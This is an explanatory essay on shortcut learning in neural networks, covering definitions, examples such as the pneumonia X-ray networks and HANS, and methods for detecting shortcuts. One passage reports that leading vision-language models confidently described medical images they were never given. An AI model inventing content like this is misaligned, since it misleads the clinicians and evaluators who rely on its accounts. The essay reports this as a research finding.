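# Shortcut learning and structured understanding in models trained on data

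## What a shortcut is and what it would mean to know the rule

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to get right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies those answers in the training data. In a well-known case, researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It did well on further scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of many such failures, explains that the network had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appeared on that hospital's images. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital while having learned little about pneumonia.

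A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue no longer occurs with the answer. The *intended rule* is the one the designers wanted the model to learn, and it keeps working when incidental cues change. The metal token and the disease had a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link that exists for some reason other than the cue's relevance to the answer.

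### How a network comes to have a rule

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one as a classifier, engineers collect example inputs paired with their right answers and set the parameters to random values. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures the gap between those outputs and the right answers as a single number, the loss. An optimiser calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. Training one network may repeat this step, known as gradient descent, many thousands of times.

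Language models go through much the same loop. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the right answer as the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the training collection. Developers then train the model further on instructions, human ratings of its replies, and problems that require reasoning.

This loop does not check how the network reaches an answer. Two rules that give identical outputs on every training example have identical loss, so the examples cannot determine which one the network learns. That depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

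Engineers usually check a finished network with a *same-distribution test* (i.i.d. in the literature), in which they shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Because the split is random, any cue that accompanies the answer in the training set, including the metal tokens, also accompanies it in the test set. A high score therefore shows that the network has some rule that works for data of this kind, but not which rule.

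Models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes such things as the starting parameters, can score almost the same on an ordinary test and still perform differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed gave image classifiers substantially different results on corrupted images, though the ordinary test barely distinguished between them. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six training runs of one speech-recognition model. The six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings from the corpus used in training, but spread over 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. Neither result identifies a particular shortcut, but the ordinary test would have been no guide to which of the six speech models would do best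 on the other collection.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a simple toy case. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. All three score perfectly on the training images and on new images made the same way, so there is no way to tell from the images which rule the experimenters intended.

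They then trained a plain network, with three fully connected layers of 1,024 units each, for five passes through the data. It reached 100% accuracy in training but only 51.0% on 2,000 new images with the shapes scattered over the whole canvas. A location rule would produce about that score, since a star in a random place lands in a "star" quarter half the time.

Location seems an odd rule to a human, because neither left versus right nor top versus bottom predicts the answer on its own, so the network had to combine the two. But a fully connected network receives every pixel as a separate input, and nothing built into it treats a star moved ten pixels as the same star. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere on the image. The one that Geirhos and colleagues trained for comparison also averaged the filters' responses over the canvas, which discards most of the information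 about position. With the same data and loss function, it learned a different rule and scored 100% on both sets.

The convolutional network's score of 100% could have come from learning shape or from counting white pixels, because the test moved the shapes around without changing their sizes. Only images with shapes of random size could distinguish between these two explanations. The table shows what each of five rules would give on four sets of images.

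| Rule | Training images | New images, same recipe | Shapes anywhere | Shapes of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up the memorised training image | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

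Geirhos and colleagues arrange such rules in four nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule. Most of these are useless, such as the rule that answers "star" whenever there is a white pixel, when moons have white pixels too. The second set contains the rules that solve the training data, and the third contains those that also solve a same-distribution test. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which also solves *shifted tests* (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., in the literature), whose examples differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that solve the same-distribution test but not shifted tests.

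People decide which rule counts as the intended one. A warehouse operator who wanted to know which shelf an object came from would treat location as the intended rule and shape as the shortcut.

Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Some define a shortcut by its failure under a shift in the data, others by the lack of a causal connection between cue and answer. These definitions usually pick out the same rules, but not always. Standard image networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" because they rely on texture. Texture is connected to being an elephant, but a rule that uses only texture fails on this picture, so only the first definition clearly counts it as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a probabilistic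 definition, in which the spurious part of the input carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. Strictly, this excludes the stars and moons example, where the network used location even though shape alone determines the answer and location adds no information. Defining shortcuts by failed tests covers both cases, but then whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which shifts someone has thought to test.

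### Failures that are not shortcuts

Overfitting is the easiest problem to distinguish from shortcut learning. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its particular training examples, so it does badly on new examples of the same kind. Ordinary tests use such examples, so they detect overfitting but not shortcuts.

Memorised test questions are a separate problem, common in language models because their training data include much of the internet. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched or beat human scores on a set of established tests, but those tests were probably in its training data. When other researchers wrote a new set, the model scored about 10 percentage points lower than people. New questions solve the memorisation problem, but if they follow the old pattern,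 a shortcut will still work because they contain the same cue.

A model may also fail a shifted test because it lacks ability, since the new examples may be harder or require knowledge it doesn't have. We can distinguish this from a shortcut by looking at which wrong answer the model gives. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow instructions in words. In training, each task was paired with an irrelevant visual cue. The shifted test mixes the pairs, so the robot receives the instruction for one task and the cue for another. The "shortcut rate" is the share of all these trials in which the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. A robot that attempts the instructed task but fails does not add to that rate, though the trial still counts as a failure.

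The same reasoning applies to an AI agent in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). Its developers used reward training, which reinforces a model's own higher-scoring attempts. Factual questions came with a pair of answer tags and called for a web search, while mathematical questions called for running code. The agent learned to choose the right tool for each kind of question, but when the experimenters added the tags to a mathematical question, the tags overrode that ability and the agent searched the web.

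Some failures remain hard to classify. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, an early model, still answered as if the label would fool the person. This looks like a shortcut based on the familiar wording of the story. But a later study found that many such errors disappeared once the question stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, which suggests that the model failed partly because it lacked this fact.

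### Horses, rats and students

Animals can learn shortcuts too. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also needed the questioner to know the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped at that signal. Pfungst had run a shifted test, in which he broke the link between the cue and the answer.

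Geirhos and colleagues also describe, from a personal communication, laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although rat eyes are poorly equipped for it, but were in fact smelling the paint. They also compare shortcut learning to studying for an exam. Bob memorises a chapter on Hannibal the night before, while Alice has spent weeks trying to understand the period. The exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob gets the better mark. Educational researchers call his method surface learning and find that it helps on typical multiple-choice exams but tends to fail on essay questions. Bob's strategy suits one type of exam, even though he hasn't seen the questions in advance, and as long as teachers set only that type, neither they nor Bob have a reason to notice its limits.

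### What knowing the rule would look like

Passing one more shifted test rules out one more shortcut, but it would help to also describe what a model has learned when it isn't relying on a shortcut. The standard illustration comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position very precisely. Newton's laws yield those ellipses and also explain them, in terms of masses and forces that apply to much else. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) treat this progression as the model of human understanding in general, which relies on highly compressed accounts of causes that need little data and carry over to new situations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain the term *world model*, an internal representation of the states and laws of the process that produced the data, and notes that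 researchers often leave the term vague.

Structured understanding is less vague when defined by what a model can do. One sign of it is that the model gives the same answers for inputs that share an underlying state. In the board game Othello, two different orders of play can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend on the position, so a model that knows the game should treat the two sequences alike. It should also distinguish between different positions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures both properties, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would automatically have the first.

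A model that knows the rule should also predict correctly under *intervention*, when someone sets a variable's value instead of just observing it. If an experimenter doubles the sun's mass in a simulation, orbital periods fitted to the original solar system will be wrong, but Newton's law will give the new ones.

Another sign of knowing a rule is being able to apply it to a new task with little extra training. Someone who has grasped gravitation from orbits needs little help to calculate forces. Vafa and colleagues took a network that already predicted orbits accurately and gave it a small set of force measurements to learn from. The forces it then predicted implied different laws of gravitation for different slices of the data. They conclude that the network had acquired piecemeal *heuristics*, which are partial rules that give right answers on some range of inputs without covering the whole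 task.

The last mark is one compact rule in place of many local ones. The clearest example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that the network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined the network's internal workings found that it now turned each number into an angle and added by rotating around a circle. They also found that the change depended on a penalty for large parameters, which was high when the network stored memorised sums.

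A system can have some of these marks without the others. A complete table of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 would treat equal sums equally and never make a mistake, but it would contain no compact rule. The rotating circuit does contain one, but it stays fixed after training and does not adapt to new kinds of problem. Large language models often fall between these two cases. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude runs several mechanisms in parallel, one of which puts the sum at roughly 92 while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they produce the correct answer, 95, without relying on a single rule. Beckmann and Queloz call the typical language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with memorised text, shortcuts and general procedures all active at once.

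For that reason they replace the yes-or-no question with three tiers: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping the principles that connect the facts. Understanding becomes a matter of degree and can differ from task to task within one model. Mitchell and Krakauer prefer to speak of distinct modes of understanding, human and otherwise, though *Understanding Understanding* (2024) observes that they offer no definition of their own. They also ask whether it still makes sense to call correlations spurious if a system succeeds by using them on a scale that no human could handle. Under a definition based on tests, it does only if the correlations break under some realistic conditions.

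Researchers were still arguing about this in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discussed both an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics and Mitchell's finding that reasoning models can solve visual puzzles using surface-level shortcuts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought it was more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell thought the models need to get right answers for the right reasons if people are to trust them in general, not only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result.

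### Four views of what training produces

Researchers also disagree about which kind of rule a model will usually learn from training. Some expect it to learn a shortcut, because gradient descent has a *simplicity bias*, meaning that it tends to settle on the simplest cue that suffices. Others hold that a model cannot learn causes from observation alone, because the same observations fit several causal explanations, and only interventions or added assumptions can decide between them. Those who believe in scale expect a model with enough parameters, data and computation to learn the rule eventually, because a rule that covers every case fits better than many cues that each cover a few. A fourth group thinks the result depends mainly on data design and the training signal, and expects a model of any size to learn the rule when the examples and rewards penalise the shortcut, and to keep the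 shortcut when they do not.

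## Detecting shortcuts by changing the test data

When test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a model that uses a shortcut can score as well as one that uses the intended rule, so researchers have to change the test to tell them apart. They can withhold part of the input, collect examples at a new site, write examples in which a suspected cue misleads, make small edits to existing examples, or separately score the examples that conflict with the cue. Researchers who disagree about why models learn shortcuts mostly accept the results of these tests.

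### Withholding part of the input

In textual inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it answered 67.0% of the test questions correctly on SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, a more varied one. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

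The cues came from the way people had made the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers, and they seem to have developed time-saving habits. They often made a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "no", an open case by adding a reason or purpose, and an implied sentence by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors for the implied sentence and into puppies running to catch a stick for the open one. The word "cat" also suggested a contradiction, probably because many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. Other datasets had similar problems. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a comparison in which hypothesis-only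 models did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

If a classifier beats chance using only the hypothesis, the dataset contains a cue, but a model given both sentences may not rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore trained three strong models of the time on both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly and 72.7% on those the classifier had missed. Reliance on the cues would produce such a gap, but questions without a telltale word may also be harder for other reasons.

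Difficulty can also distort the comparison. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. In its second round, a model trained on both premise and hypothesis scored 43.3%, and a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6%. The scores were close because the questions were too hard for the model to gain much from the premise. If the hypotheses had given the answers away, both scores would have been high.

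Researchers have since used the same procedure on models that answer questions about images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from questions based on the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) removed them from questions in Polish exams for medical specialists.

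| Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged to need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 140 Polish exam questions that depend mainly on the image | 73.6% | 54.3% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the questions in the last two rows. GPT-5.6 used the images, which raised its score by 19 points, but it also answered more than half of the questions correctly without them.

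Some of the help came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20%. Given only the answer options for Polish exam questions that had never had an image, GPT-5.6 picked the right answer 42.9% of the time. Pokrywka and colleagues print one item that suggests how a model can do this. It shows a scan of a head injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four of the statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, while the fifth gives the cause of a different kind of bleed. A doctor could find the odd one out without looking at the scan. This takes medical knowledge, and it counts as a shortcut only because the examiners wanted to test whether candidates can read a scan.

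When an image is missing, the best response is to say so, but ordinary scoring counts that as an error. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions without images because it often refused to answer. Most newer models don't refuse. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models confidently described images they had not been given, and that without images they kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks. They also trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

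When Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on questions without their images, it generally scored lower if the prompt said that the image was missing and asked it to guess than if the prompt didn't mention this. Benchmark designers often use the guessing prompt to find questions that don't need their images, so they have probably missed some. Removing every question that a model answers correctly without its image can remove too many. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and had to discard about 75% of three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so luck may explain many of the removals. The filter also keeps only questions that these models answered wrongly without the image, which may be why GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on one benchmark with the images restored, lower than random guessing would.

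A model's score without images also needs a suitable baseline. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of chest X-ray questions correctly, but answering "No" every time scored 52.0%. The benefit of adding images can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

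Accuracy can rise while a model's use of the image falls. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that reward training raised a model's accuracy on 100 medical questions from 50% to 57% with the correct images, but from 25% to 44% when the images were shuffled among the questions. Most of the gain did not depend on seeing the right image.

### Testing at a new site

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the network that recognised hospitals by a metal token. The researchers had 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network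 trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans scored 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues tested a network for detecting pneumonia on pooled scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, where it reached an AUC of 0.931. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of the scans without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, so that identifying the hospital could not improve its score, the AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This test revealed the shortcut without any data from a new hospital.

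Performance can also drop at a new site because the patients differ or because the hospitals label scans differently. The labeling did differ here, since Mount Sinai scans were labeled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To isolate the effect of the shortcut, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the distribution of those cases between the two sources changed.

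| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a scan's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on test scans from the hospitals it was trained on. Its Indiana scores were lower with every unbalanced set than with the balanced one. These scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia; the original network's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. That network also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on either source alone (0.725 and 0.756), although the intervals overlap. The shortcut had greatly inflated its score on scans from the training hospitals, but pooling the data may still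 have helped it in Indiana.

COVID-19 detectors could use an even easier shortcut. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained them on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images from a collection others assembled from scientific articles and websites, and negative images from the NIH archive. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse elsewhere, even though their positive and negative examples came from the same region.

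DeGrave and colleagues checked for other explanations of the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, and it persisted when Spanish scans were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This second check ruled out the possibility that the drop came from infected patients with normal-looking lungs. They then swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative scans. A marker in the style common among positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

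A network can also perform well at a second hospital by using a shortcut that still works there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in scans from both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, sex would help predict the disease in both, and the external test would not expose the shortcut.

### Writing examples in which the cue misleads

When researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can write examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues' cat with an elephant's skin is one such example for images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that textual inference models answered "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The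 actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. The first is that a premise implies any unbroken run of words within it, and the second is that a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all.

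They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four scored well on the MultiNLI test set, with BERT at about 84%. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. Random errors would have appeared in both cases. When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT never gave the right answer.

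People also found the test harder than MultiNLI. Online workers scored 76% on a sample, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or not (77%), so their errors did not follow the rule. Three linguists averaged 97%. Most of the models were capable of doing better, since they scored very well after McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to their training data. These results come from models from 2019 and earlier, so they don't show how today's much larger language models handle such sentences.

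### Editing existing examples

Templates produce rather uniform sentences, and a model might fail on them because they look unusual. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that a dataset's creators instead make small edits to its test examples that change the right answer but keep most incidental features. For example, if a statement says that two photographs show two dogs face to face, changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" makes it false. The editors don't check which changes make a model fail, because that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

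Gardner and colleagues edited test examples from ten language datasets and tested one strong model on each dataset. All ten models scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a set of reading questions that involve counting and arithmetic. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right.

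Consistency, meaning how often a model gets both the original and the edited version right, can show patterns that the separate scores do not. On film reviews, a model classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly. If its mistakes on the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 79% of the time, and the actual figure was 77.8%. A grammatical parser was tested on working out what a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the forks go with the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", the meatballs go with the spaghetti. The parser scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. If its mistakes were unrelated, it would get both right 30% of the time, but the actual figure was 17.3%. Getting one version right made it less likely to get the other right, as one would expect if the parser mostly relied on the words that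 the edit left unchanged.

An edit can also make an example harder or less clear. To check this, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions on each of four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews, but by 6.8 on Quoref, a test of whether readers can tell whom a passage refers to. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty may account for part of that drop. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody made.

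The ten models are all from 2020 or earlier, but newer models also have trouble with edited questions. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The number of times GPT-5 stuck to the old answer would be more informative.

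Other edits should leave the answer, or at least the method of finding it, unchanged. GSM-Symbolic, for example, changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems but not the method of solution. Gu and colleagues reordered the answer options in the 175 NEJM questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the images but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. These are differences of ten and eight questions, too few to show much about whether the model is sensitive to order.

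### Scoring the conflicting group separately

Sometimes the test set already contains examples that conflict with the cue, but too few to affect the overall score much. In an invented test of 1,000 items with two possible answers, a cue points to the right answer in 950 items and to the wrong answer in the other 50. A model that gets 98% of the first group right (931 items) and 40% of the second (20 items) has an overall accuracy of 95.1%. A model that only followed the cue would score 95.0%. If half the items conflicted with the cue, the first model's expected accuracy would be (98 + 40) / 2 = 69%, and the cue-follower's would be 50%.

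*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, here 40%. With only 50 items in that group, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 54%, so the test cannot show whether the cue misleads the model more often than not. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 conflicting items. If they made up 5% of the data, the tester would have to collect about 20,000 items to find them.

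The best-known dataset for this kind of test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A test set with the same proportions would contain too few of these images to measure accuracy on them, so they put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data.

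A standard image network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but did much worse on new exceptions of this kind. After a single pass through the training data, a network scored 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

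Worst-group figures vary much more than averages do. For standard training on Waterbirds, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 98.08% ± 0.20 but a worst-group accuracy of 70.65% ± 3.32. Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, more than ten points lower, although the two averages differ by less than one point. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also tends to underestimate a model's worst-group accuracy, because the lowest score is often partly due to chance.

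Test results can also depend on which examples make up a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several training methods on Waterbirds after changing which species made up the smallest group. Most of the existing methods did notably worse, even though the relation between birds and backgrounds was the same. The study also used a version of the dataset with corrected labels, because a few wrong labels can noticeably change a small group's score.

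### Cues that nobody has thought of

Researchers must already suspect a particular cue before they can score a conflicting group or write a test like HANS. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a set of COVID-19 X-rays for one named cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish positive scans from negative ones, the set contains that cue. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. But this rules out only the tested cues in those three collections. One of them came from BIMCV, a Spanish image bank. DeGrave and colleagues had also used positive scans from BIMCV, with negatives from a different archive, and found that the patient's position differed between the two sources.

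A network can find a cue that people easily overlook. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test scans. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could have used these differences to predict pneumonia even if all its data came from one hospital.

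Testing a model at a new site can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess the cue, but only if the cue is less useful there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network can learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could do well at many new hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

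## Detecting shortcuts by looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for cues that nobody has suspected by examining how a model computes its answers.

### Maps of what drove an answer

An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel, by how much it contributed to the model's answer. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. In symbols, R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j, where R_i is unit i's score and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Researchers can display these scores as a heatmap.

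*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on the ordinary test. Maps of the image regions that influenced each answer highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network, but the lower left corner for the other, an older design. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed before. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

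Checking maps one at a time is slow and can be misleading. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model's maps may look fine on images that lack the cue. If a cue appears in 1% of images, someone who checks the maps for 60 random images has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of never seeing it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the maps automatically. They computed a map for every image of a class, shrank them to the same size and measured how similar they were. A clustering algorithm then found groups of maps that resembled each other much more than they resembled the rest, and a person looked at examples from each group. The older classifier's horse maps formed four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

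The same procedure found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed substantially.

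Delzer and Bender tested clustering with little data and very few exceptions to the cue, and found that it worked less well with complex features and severe imbalance. Heatmaps show where the evidence is, but not which property of that region matters. The map highlights an object whether the network recognises it by colour or by shape. Clustering scores from deeper layers can help, because networks tend to represent such properties more separately there.

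### Tests with planted shortcuts

A copyright tag is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue they added.

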